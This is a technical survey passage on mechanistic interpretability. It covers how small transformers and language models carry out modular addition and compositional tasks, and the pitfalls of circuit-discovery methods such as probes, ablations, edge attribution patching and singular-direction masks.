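The third step is linear in the two values from the second step, so a matrix can carry it out. The result is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$, because the cosine of zero is 1.

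Take $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$. The sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. With $k = 1$, each step of 1 is an angle of about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 becomes $(-0.22, -0.97)$ and 4 becomes $(-0.90, -0.43)$, with the cosine first. The second step gives

$$\cos: \; (-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) \approx -0.22$$

$$\sin: \; (-0.97)(-0.90) + (-0.22)(-0.43) \approx 0.97$$

(computed before rounding), and $(-0.22, 0.97)$ is the point for 2. The third step then scores all seven candidates:

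| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with $k = 1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Sum of scores with $k = 1, 2, 3$ | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but the answers 1 and 3 score almost as high. Adding the other frequencies widens the gap, because their waves all peak together only at the correct answer. The model trained on addition modulo 113 used five frequencies.

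Representing the intermediate variable here, the sum of the two angles, requires a plane. The numbers 1 and 6 have the same cosine, 0.62, and differ only in their sines, which are 0.78 and −0.78. Adding cosines at other frequencies doesn't help, because 1 and 6 have equal cosines at every frequency. A slanted direction in the plane could give all seven numbers different values, but the formulas in the second and third steps still need both coordinates.

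Suppose we intervene to change the stored sum from 2, at $(-0.22, 0.97)$, to 6, at $(0.62, -0.78)$, but patch only the cosine direction. The result is $(0.62, 0.97)$, which lies off the circle. Its angle is closest to that of 1, so the model would answer 1. Patching the whole plane would give 6, but someone who tested the cosine direction alone could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't store the sum there.

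Nanda and colleagues found the variable by working backwards from the logits. The matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the logits is almost exactly a combination of ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. Projecting the neurons' activations onto these directions gave values close to $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. Each function accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in its projection.

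They then checked that the model relies on these values. Keeping only the part of the MLP's activations that lies along the ten directions halved the model's loss, a measure of prediction error. Removing that part raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 numbers. They also replaced each of 433 neurons with a formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency. This increased the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. These checks are strong evidence that the model needs the stated variables and little else, but they are not quite the third test, which would set the sum to a new value and check for the matching answer.

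The same network also shows why accuracy on familiar inputs is a poor guide to what a network has learned. It first memorised the training pairs, and its accuracy on other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay in generalisation known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the training loss depended on the five frequencies and found that the rotation circuit had been growing since about pass 1,400. For thousands of passes, the network contained both a memorised table and a partly built algorithm, and no one could have told them apart from its perfect score on the training pairs.

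Finding the variables also depends on looking for them in the right form. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 first turns multiplication into addition by using discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 5 is $3^5$ and 4 is $3^4$. Adding the exponents gives 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and $3^3$ is 6 modulo 7, the same remainder as $5 \times 4 = 20$. The transformer's frequencies are sparse once the numbers are ordered by their logarithms. Multiplication had seemed to use a messier method than addition because the same analysis found many frequencies instead of a few, which the paper argues was an artefact of the analysis.

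### The clock and the pizza

Zhong and colleagues call the rotation procedure the clock, and they found that networks can also add by what they call the pizza. The pizza starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. By a standard identity, the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(w_k\tfrac{a-b}{2}\big)\,\big(\cos(w_k\tfrac{a+b}{2}),\ \sin(w_k\tfrac{a+b}{2})\big)$$

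where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, but possibly on opposite sides of it. With $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, for example, 5 and 4 average to $(-0.56, -0.70)$, whereas 1 and 1, which also sum to 2, average to $(0.62, 0.78)$, in exactly the opposite direction. The network therefore has to treat the two sides alike, which takes something like an absolute value. ReLU neurons, which set negative numbers to zero, can do this easily. The clock needs multiplication, which attention can provide because it multiplies its weights by its values.

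The two procedures also predict different logits:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \big|\cos(w_k\tfrac{a-b}{2})\big|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm makes its confidence depend on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. In the example, $5 + 4$ and $6 + 3$ both give 2, but the factor is 0.90 for the first pair and only 0.22 for the second, because 6 and 3 are nearly opposite each other on the circle. A second frequency can make up for this, since the factor for $6 + 3$ is 0.90 when $k = 2$.

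Zhong and colleagues compared their constant-attention network with a standard one-layer transformer, both trained to add $a$ and $b$ modulo 59. On three circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the clock formula about 75%. When they kept only one circle in the embedding, this network's accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4% and the standard transformer's was 100%. They also measured how independent the correct answer's logit was of the distance between $a$ and $b$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard transformer 0.85.

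Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They downloaded the trained networks of Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to groups of MLP neurons that share a frequency. If attention had already added the angles, as the clock requires, all input pairs with the same sum would land on the same point of a circle. Instead, the pairs filled a disc in both networks, as expected from averaging, and two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise argues for one shared algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors.

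The evidence for a shared first step is good, but it concerns the values before the neurons' non-linear function. Nanda and colleagues found the cosine and sine of the summed angle after that function. The pizza algorithm also produces them there, multiplied by its extra factor, so their main finding holds under either account, and the disagreement is over how the network computes these values. A shared first step also doesn't by itself explain why the two networks' logits depend so differently on the distance between $a$ and $b$. Whether the networks run one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail the stated procedure includes, so anyone who claims to have found an algorithm should specify which steps the claim covers.

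### Represented but not passed on

The second test is much easier to pass than the third, because researchers can often find a variable with a linear probe, a separate linear model trained to predict the variable from a network's activations. Darade and Thorat (2026) show in *Represented Is Not Computed* how misleading a successful probe can be.

They trained ten-layer transformers to extract one digit of a number written in another base. The inputs are a number $N$ up to 999, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a digit position $D$, counted from zero at the right. The answer is

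$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For $N = 200$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the quotient is 12.5, which rounds down to 12, so the answer is 12. The formula suggests an obvious procedure: compute $B^D$, divide, round down, and take the remainder. Across three training runs, the models got 99.83% of answers right on average for combinations of $N$ and $B$ that they hadn't seen in training.

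The probes seemed to confirm the procedure. At the position of the token for $D$, they recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. The final answer was easiest to recover late in the network, at the positions that produce the output. A linear model given only the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 for the quotient, so the quotient was far easier to recover from the residual stream than from the inputs.

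Darade and Thorat then tested whether the output positions use the quotient at $D$'s position. In a prompt that the model had answered correctly, they replaced only the keys and values that the output positions read from $D$'s position, at every layer, with those from a donor prompt. In separate tests, the donor differed only in $N$, only in $B$ or only in $D$. The quotient depends on all three, so if the output positions were reading it, each kind of donor should have changed the answer.

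| What differs in the donor | Kept the original answer | Switched to the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

Patching transferred only $D$, the requested digit position. For example, a donor with $N = 100$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$ has a quotient of 6.25 and an answer of 6. Patching it into the prompt with $N = 200$ would leave the answer at 12. The output positions take $D$ from that token and ignore the quotient, although a probe can decode the quotient there.

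A little algebra shows how this is possible. Suppose the vector at $D$'s position is $h = h_0 + q\,d$, where $q$ is the quotient and $d$ the direction that stores it. A probe can choose its own direction to recover $q$. A later head is limited to what its weights pick up. If it reads through a matrix $W$, it receives

$$Wh = Wh_0 + q\,Wd$$

and when $Wd = 0$, changing $q$ has no effect on it at all.

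The quotient can be present for reasons unrelated to its use. Probes recovered the intermediate values quite well even in untrained networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Random weights mix the inputs in many ways, and one mixture may happen to correlate with the quotient. Darade and Thorat also suggest that, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, computations useful at the output positions may produce similar values at other positions.

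To see how the inputs reach the answer, they searched for a small set of attention links between token positions that was enough for the task. Working backwards from the output, they kept a link only if removing it clearly lowered accuracy. The resulting circuits kept 28.33% of the possible links and got 93.40% of answers right, compared with 99.83% for the full models. The three circuits used 18 different links between them, and 17 of these were in all three. In these circuits, information about $N$, $B$ and $D$ travels along mostly separate routes and comes together only at the output positions.

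This is strong evidence against the route the probes suggested, but it doesn't rule out the procedure. Darade and Thorat didn't decompose the computation at the output positions, so the model could still divide and round down there. The search also doesn't show that its circuits are the only ones or the smallest.

### Procedures that run through several heads

Some circuits are both compositional and algorithmic. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied one in a small transformer with two layers that read the prompt and two that write the answer. Each prompt defines symbols and functions, then asks a question that combines them in a new way:

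- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink
- Question: A S B

The example shows that S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so the answer is "blue red blue". The model answered 94% of new prompts correctly. An earlier version of the work, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, writes the procedure as pseudocode. In outline, it has three steps:

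1. *Unbind.* Replace each colour in the function's example with the position of the symbol it came from. Pink came from D, the third symbol, and blue from B, the first, so the example becomes 3, 1, 3.
2. *Rebind.* Find the colours at those positions in the question. Position 1 holds A, which is red, and position 3 holds B, which is blue.
3. *Produce.* Put these colours into the pattern, giving blue, red, blue.

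Separate heads carry out the parts of each step. To produce the first word, one chain of heads brings the number 3 from the function's example into the query of a final output head. Another chain uses B's position in the question to attach the number 3 to the word "blue", and that number enters the output head's key. The output head attends to the word whose number matches and copies it. An induction head does something similar with tokens, but this circuit's intermediate variable is a position, so it can handle colours in new combinations.

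Tang and colleagues tested this variable by swapping the position information of the question's two symbols at the start of the chain that leads to the key, leaving the query unchanged. If the model follows the procedure, the output head should then attend to the other colour, and it did. Randomly shuffling the position information did not have this effect. The swap comes closer to the third test than an ablation does, because it tests whether a specific wrong value of the variable produces a specific wrong result.

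The edit controlled the final answers less well. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, but it would have fallen much further if the edited chain alone determined the output. Tang and colleagues attribute this to other heads that play the same role, and found that removing any single head did little harm. The procedure also works only on a narrow range of inputs. Writing the question as "S A B" instead of "A S B" reduced accuracy to chance, because the circuit relies on the function symbol coming second.

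Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations to identify the function that S performs. The probes did no better than chance, which fits the account in which the model only moves positions around, without first working out what S does and storing the result. However, a linear probe can miss information stored in another form.

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found a circuit that looks up the values of variables and then adds them. Their prompts assign numbers to variables and end with a sum to compute modulo 59, such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?". The model has two layers with one head each, and an MLP only in the second. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable before it, and the final token attends to the two items it has to add. In the second layer, the final token finds the right numbers by matching the variables in the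 sum to those in the assignments. These attention steps form a modified induction circuit, and the MLP then adds the numbers.

If $a$ and $b$ are now the embeddings of the two numbers, the adding part is

$$W_U\,\text{MLP}_2\big(W_{OV}^{(2)}a + W_{OV}^{(2)}b\big)$$

Exoo and colleagues ran this part on its own for every pair of numbers, and it was right 99.94% of the time. The MLP's input was nearly the same whether the prompt gave a number directly or through a variable, so the model reuses one adding circuit for both. The model was also 99.4% accurate on pairs of numbers it had never added in training, and 99.6% accurate on variables in places where they had never appeared.

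The inputs to the MLP's neurons closely matched a sum of waves, one in each number, which is also the form Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe. The detailed analysis covers only one training run of a very small model, but the two properties are separate there, since matching variables to numbers needs two heads in sequence and the addition takes place in one MLP.

### Arithmetic in language models

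It is less clear whether large language models add by an algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) argues that the models use a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each recognise a simple numerical pattern and promote answers that fit it. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that models place numbers on a spiral and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. Researchers at Anthropic (2025) described parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of which estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. For $27 + 45$, an estimate of around 70 and a last digit of 2 together give 72.

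These accounts are more similar than they appear. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites both Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark for the finding that language models represent numbers on several circles at once. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 4 could be one heuristic among many or part of a circle with a period of 10.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence for a shared procedure. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. They report that the model computes $6 + 8 = 14$ by ordinary base-10 addition and then converts 14 to February. The waves it uses have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not the period of 12 that addition modulo 12 would suggest. The model also represents the months in a circle, but this is another structure that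 is present in a model's activations and that the model does not compute with.

The addition relies on 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP, and the model uses the same neurons for all the tasks studied. Separate groups of these neurons each compute the sum modulo one period. A single group leaves the answer ambiguous, since 4 and 14 are the same modulo 10, but the groups together can determine it. This is consistent with both many partial computations in parallel and a stated procedure with intermediate variables.

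The third test can distinguish between the accounts. If the model computes a general sum as an intermediate step, changing that sum from 14 to 15 on all the circles at once should change the answer from February to March, and the same edit in plain addition should change the answer from 14 to 15. If the model instead used a collection of unrelated heuristics, there would be no reason to expect one edit to work across tasks and the whole range of numbers.

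## Why multi-step circuits are harder to find than single heads

Finding a single important head in GPT-2 small means testing 144 candidates. Composition makes a multi-step circuit harder to find, because some of its heads may barely affect the output directly and there are far more combinations of heads than single heads. Redundancy, misleading attention patterns and dependence on the search method undermine claims about single heads too, but they are a bigger problem for a chain because every head in it has to be identified correctly. If a method identified each head of a four-head chain correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, it would get the whole chain right only 41% of the time.

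### Heads that act through other heads

Wang and colleagues began their search for the IOI circuit by path patching from each head straight to the logits, which isolates the head's direct effect. Only five heads stood out, all in the last three layers. The full circuit has 26 heads, so a ranking by direct effect would have missed the other 21.

This is only a problem for methods that measure direct effects. Ordinary activation patching can also detect early heads, because it lets a change pass through all the later layers. It doesn't show which route the change takes, so Wang and colleagues traced the route backwards. They patched only each head's contribution to the name movers' queries, which led them to the four S-inhibition heads, and then looked for the heads that feed into those. At each stage they had to choose which inputs to trace. They left out the name movers' values because these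 heads seem simply to copy tokens, and their keys because the correct name comes early in the sentence, where there is still little information about the task. Both reasons are sensible, but with a wrong guess they could have missed a whole branch of the circuit.

Automated methods avoid these guesses by scoring every edge. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, patches edges one at a time and prunes those that have little effect on the final output. It counts effects that pass through any later heads, so it can detect an important edge between two early heads. This answers much of the objection about direct effects, but ACDC can still miss a signal that spreads over many edges. Suppose an early head sends the same signal to ten later heads, and cutting each connection lowers the logit difference by 0.05. If the effects add up, the head's total effect is 0.5, yet a threshold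 of 0.1 per edge would remove all ten connections.

### The number of possible chains

A chain of $k$ heads in GPT-2 small needs $k$ different layers, one of 12 heads in each, and one of three channels (query, key or value) for each link. The number of possible chains is therefore

$$\binom{12}{k}\, 12^k\, 3^{k-1}$$

| Candidates in GPT-2 small | Number |
|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 |
| Ordered pairs of heads in different layers | 9,504 |
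| The same pairs, with a channel for each | 28,512 |
| Three-head chains, with channels | 3,421,440 |
| Four-head chains, with channels | 277,136,640 |

The longest chain in the IOI circuit has four heads. These counts ignore token positions and MLPs. Wu and Barez's count of 32,491 edges includes the 28,512 edges between heads and the edges that involve MLPs, the embedding or the logits.

Searching for the directions that heads use to communicate makes the search larger. Each head has 64 dimensions, so its QK and OV matrices have up to 64 singular directions on each side. For each link between two heads, there are $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ possible pairs of a direction the first head writes and a direction the second head reads. Across the 28,512 links, that makes about 117 million pairs.

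No one has to test all of these separately. Every chain is made of edges, so scores for 28,512 edges cover the links of all 277 million four-head chains. Overlaps between directions are also cheap, since one matrix product gives all 4,096 for a link without running the model. But patching each edge takes two runs of the model, which for GPT-2 small comes to about 65,000 runs per prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces them with an estimate. If an edge carries the vector $e$ on the clean prompt and $e'$ on the corrupted one, and $L$ is the performance measure, then

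$$\text{estimated drop in } L = (e - e')^\top \nabla_e L$$

The gradient $\nabla_e L$ measures how $L$ responds to a tiny change in $e$. We can compute it for every edge at once with a few runs of the model.

The gradient-based estimate of a patch's effect fails when a large change has a different effect from a tiny one. Suppose an edge carries a number $x$ and performance is $\min(x, 1)$, with $x = 3$ on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value lowers performance by 1, but the gradient at $x = 3$ is 0, so the estimated drop is 0. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. At $x = 0.5$, 1.5 and 2.5 the gradients are 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 1/3, which multiplied by the change of 3 gives the correct drop of 1.

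The combined effect of several edges isn't the sum of their separate effects, and better estimates for single edges don't solve this problem. Wu and Barez found that this matters in practice when they looked for the circuit behind a single exam question in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or 26% of the model, before its circuits did better than randomly chosen edges. Using more points along the integration path didn't help.

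Wu and Barez then had another model write nine paraphrases of each question, built one circuit from each of the ten versions, and kept the circuit that was most faithful on the original. Across a range of subjects, circuits with 5,000 edges reached an average faithfulness score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the paraphrases, EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges to reach that score. So small circuits did exist, but the edge scores were too imprecise to identify them. Some of the gain may come from having ten attempts, because Wu and Barez selected the winner by the same score they report. On one IOI prompt, though, all the 500-edge circuits they compared shared 66 edges, which would be very unlikely if the method were only finding sets of edges that scored well by chance.

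GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form $2^{144}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, possible subsets, far too many to check. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), cited in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), proves that many versions of the circuit discovery problem are computationally hard. Such results concern the worst case. They are a reason to doubt that any fast method will work on every network, but trained networks may be easier.

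### When single ablations mislead

Removing heads one at a time runs into the trouble with redundant and jointly necessary parts that Heimersheim and Nanda described for patching. Take two heads, A and B, and a behaviour worth 1 point:

| | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The behaviour needs both heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two heads together are worth 1 point in both rows. Adding up the single ablations gives 0 in the first and 2 in the second. One can measure the discrepancy as

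$$I(A,B) = \Delta(A,B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

where $\Delta$ is the drop from removing the heads in brackets. It is 1 for the redundant pair and −1 for the pair that the behaviour needs jointly. Measuring it for every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 double ablations, and there are 487,344 triples.

Redundancy makes multi-step circuits particularly hard to find. If a circuit had four steps with two interchangeable heads at each, removing any one of the eight heads would have no effect. A search by single ablations would therefore find no circuit, even though removing both heads at any step would destroy the behaviour.

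Trained models do contain this sort of redundancy. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu ablated the four first-layer heads that retrieve a codeword in a small model:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | – |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.692 |

The four separate drops add up to 0.366, about half of the joint drop. Removing four other heads from the same layer left accuracy at 0.847, so the joint drop isn't just the effect of removing any four heads. These heads run in parallel, so redundancy can hide a head's role even without composition, as it would have for anyone who tested head 3 alone.

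Wang and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small's MLPs. The model still performed well on IOI when they removed any single MLP except the first, but it could not do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first.

A model can also compensate for a removed component, an effect researchers call self-repair. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit do this, so removing a name mover changes the circuit that the ablation is supposed to measure. If a name mover normally adds 3 to the logit difference and the backups add 2 in its absence, removing it lowers the difference by only 1.

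Path patching straight to the logits would give the full 3, because it holds the other heads' outputs fixed. But measuring only direct effects misses early heads that act through later ones. Total effects can understate the contribution of late heads, and a large gap between a late head's direct and total effects is a sign of self-repair.

Learned masks partly solve this problem. Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns a mask over all the edges together, much as Mondorf and colleagues did for activations. Because many parts are off at once, training can pick up the damage from removing two interchangeable heads together. But the training objective also rewards small circuits, which favors keeping only one of the two heads. The resulting circuit would be faithful but incomplete.

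### When attention patterns mislead

Researchers often pick candidate heads by their attention patterns. If a head attends from the end of an IOI prompt to "Mary", it looks like a name mover. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested how reliable such patterns are in three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights on each token.

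The models did four tasks: IOI, completing a range of years with a later year, continuing an ordered series, and recalling which of two cities a named person lives in (variable binding). For each task, Xu selected a group of heads by their attention pattern, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. For many of these groups, Xu also removed ten random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers.

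On IOI, the three models gave three different pictures. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing each group:

| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Name movers | S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

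Pythia has heads that attend to the correct name as name movers should, one of them more sharply than any head in the other two models. Yet removing the group slightly improved the model's performance. In OLMo, removing the name movers lowered performance by 17 points, but removing random heads lowered it by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the group's effect is hard to distinguish from chance. The evidence for name movers is much clearer in OLMoE, where removing random heads lowered performance by only 0.5 points.

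Xu concludes that Pythia's name movers accompany the behaviour without causing it. But another result in the paper suggests that redundancy between groups of heads is more likely to explain at least part of this finding. Removing the name movers and S-inhibition heads together reduced performance by 53 points, 20 more than removing the S-inhibition heads alone, and made the model prefer the wrong name. The name movers may therefore matter only once other heads are gone. The ten-set comparison doesn't include a control for removing both groups.

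How much a circuit's heads seem to matter also depends on the measure used. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads barely changed its accuracy, but reduced the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95.

In Pythia, removing the five heads that best matched the expected attention pattern for variable binding unexpectedly raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of the text, as heads in these models often do, and all five attended almost as much to the wrong city as to the right one, so the match was weak evidence of their role in the task. When Xu excluded heads that mainly attend to the first token, the next five did help Pythia with the task. The same filter failed in OLMo, where it removed heads that the model uses.

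Xu reports that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share the same primary cause at a comparable effect size, but the figures for variable binding fit this poorly. Previous-token heads are the primary cause in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them lowers accuracy by 32 and 38 points, about two-fifths of each model's original accuracy. The table of ten-set controls also omits previous-token heads, which are the primary cause in five of the twelve combinations. The evidence better supports the broader finding that heads with the same attention pattern can matter a great deal in one model and not at all in another.

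Attention patterns are still useful for narrowing the search. In Pythia, removing the five heads that Xu selected for the task with years lowered performance by 69 points, while removing random heads from the same layers did not. But a claim based on attention patterns needs a causal test, whether it concerns one head or several. Results also don't carry over between models, even when the architecture and task are the same. Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found different sets of heads in six training runs that differed only in random seed.

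In the cross-model study, Xu reports that GPT-2 with 124 million parameters "does not solve IOI", with 13% accuracy and a higher probability for the correct name than the wrong one on only 57% of prompts. Wang and colleagues found the correct name ahead on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small an accuracy of 79.7%. Xu's prompts look much like the usual ones, so they probably don't explain the gap. More likely, Xu tested a different model. Xu doesn't name the checkpoint, but *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses "GPT-2 124M" for a model of the same size that was trained separately on other web text. Xu's low scores are therefore weak evidence against the standard IOI circuit.

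### When the unit and method change the result

Two circuits can look alike because of the method used to compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero. For each model's circuits, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections. They then measured overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one.

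Many heads had the same number of connections, so this overlap depended on how the procedure broke ties. Breaking ties by head number gave an overlap of 0.666, but breaking them at random gave 0.028. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that the models share much of their circuitry. For example, if the same 50 heads tie for ten places in both models, choosing by number gives identical lists and an overlap of 1, while choosing at random gives about two shared heads and an overlap of around 0.11.

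Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected from random selection weighted by the same scores. Overlap between repeated extractions also has to be compared with chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same model, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, but random sets of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77.

Other results from the same study are more encouraging, and give good evidence that the sparse model has parts it needs specifically for combining steps. Some of the proofs combined two simpler ones, such as proving "$p$ and $q$" on the way to "($p$ and $q$) or $r$". Sheng and Fu identified the parts that appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but in none of the circuits for its simpler pieces. Removing these parts from the sparse model lowered accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5%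 and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler proofs stayed above 99%. However, these results come from one training run, and in at least one task the drop was small.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. They used six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, and five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores, and they defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples. The components were heads and whole MLPs in one analysis and individual MLP neurons in another.

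| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples but not specific to a task. Removing the addition circuit, for instance, hurt other tasks about as much as removing their own circuits did. Neuron circuits were much more specific, except on IOI, where removing the circuit left accuracy unchanged. But few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

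A second scoring method, relevance patching, produced the same contrast but very different circuits. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

The lack of specificity may come partly from EAP-IG's tendency to select MLPs. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLPs, of which only 26 are MLPs. The top 10% is 23 components, and in the Gemma models over 93% of the circuit consisted of MLPs, which is about 22 here. Any two sets of 22 drawn from 26 share at least 18, so the model's circuits were almost certain to overlap. Relevance patching selected fewer MLPs and found somewhat more specific circuits, with a gap of 5.4 points instead of 0.7.

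Li and Subramani also compared only the circuits' components, not the connections between them. This is a serious omission for compositional circuits, because two tasks could use the same heads but pass different information between those heads, and the comparison would count their circuits as identical. Tasks could also use different directions within the same head or MLP, which would make whole components too coarse a unit. Smaller units don't necessarily solve the problem. In Li and Subramani's preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of learned features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

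## Directions inside a single head

Ahmad and colleagues claim that a head can perform several independent functions, each along its own singular direction, and that circuits should therefore be described in terms of these directions. To test this, they looked for the few singular directions of GPT-2 small that suffice for a task, then examined what the directions they kept in well-known heads respond to.

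### Learning a mask

GPT-2's queries, keys and values include biases, which are constant vectors added after the matrix multiplication. SVD applies only to matrices, so Ahmad and colleagues fold the biases in by putting a 1 at the front of every input vector and enlarging the matrix to match. For the attention score this gives

$$q_i^\top k_j = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ x_i\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{pmatrix} b_Q^\top b_K & b_Q^\top W_K\\ W_Q^\top b_K & W_Q^\top W_K\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ x_j\end{pmatrix}$$

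They enlarge the OV matrix and both MLP matrices in the same way and take the SVD of each. In GPT-2 small, each QK matrix then has 64 directions, each OV matrix has 65, and the two matrices of each MLP have 1,537 combined, for a total of about 37,000 across the model.

Each direction $k$ gets a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1, which training adjusts while the model's own weights stay fixed. Let $z$ be the attention-weighted average of the vectors that a head reads, and $z'$ the same average from a corrupted prompt. The masked OV matrix writes

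$$\sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top \big(m_k z + (1-m_k) z'\big)$$

A direction with a mask of 1 keeps its normal value, one with a mask of 0 takes the corrupted value, and a mask in between mixes the two. If a direction has a value of 2 on the original prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, a mask of 0.25 gives $0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-1) = -0.25$. The same masking applies to the MLP matrices. This is a form of activation patching that allows partial replacement, and it keeps the inputs to later layers close to what those layers normally receive.

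Training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's next-token probabilities $p_m$ are from the full model's probabilities $p$, and it is 0 when they agree. The second term, an L1 penalty, adds a small amount to the loss for every unit of mask value. A direction's mask stays high only if lowering it would increase the KL divergence by more than it reduces the penalty. Afterwards, Ahmad and colleagues count every direction with a mask above 0.01 as kept.

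QK matrices get no corrupted filling. Their masked score is just

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k m_k\, \sigma_k (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

so a pruned direction contributes nothing. Ahmad and colleagues argue that filling would mix two sets of similarity scores inside one softmax. Clean and corrupted prompts have similar wording, so the corrupted score could come out close to the clean one, and training would then push the mask to 0 even for a direction that the head needs.

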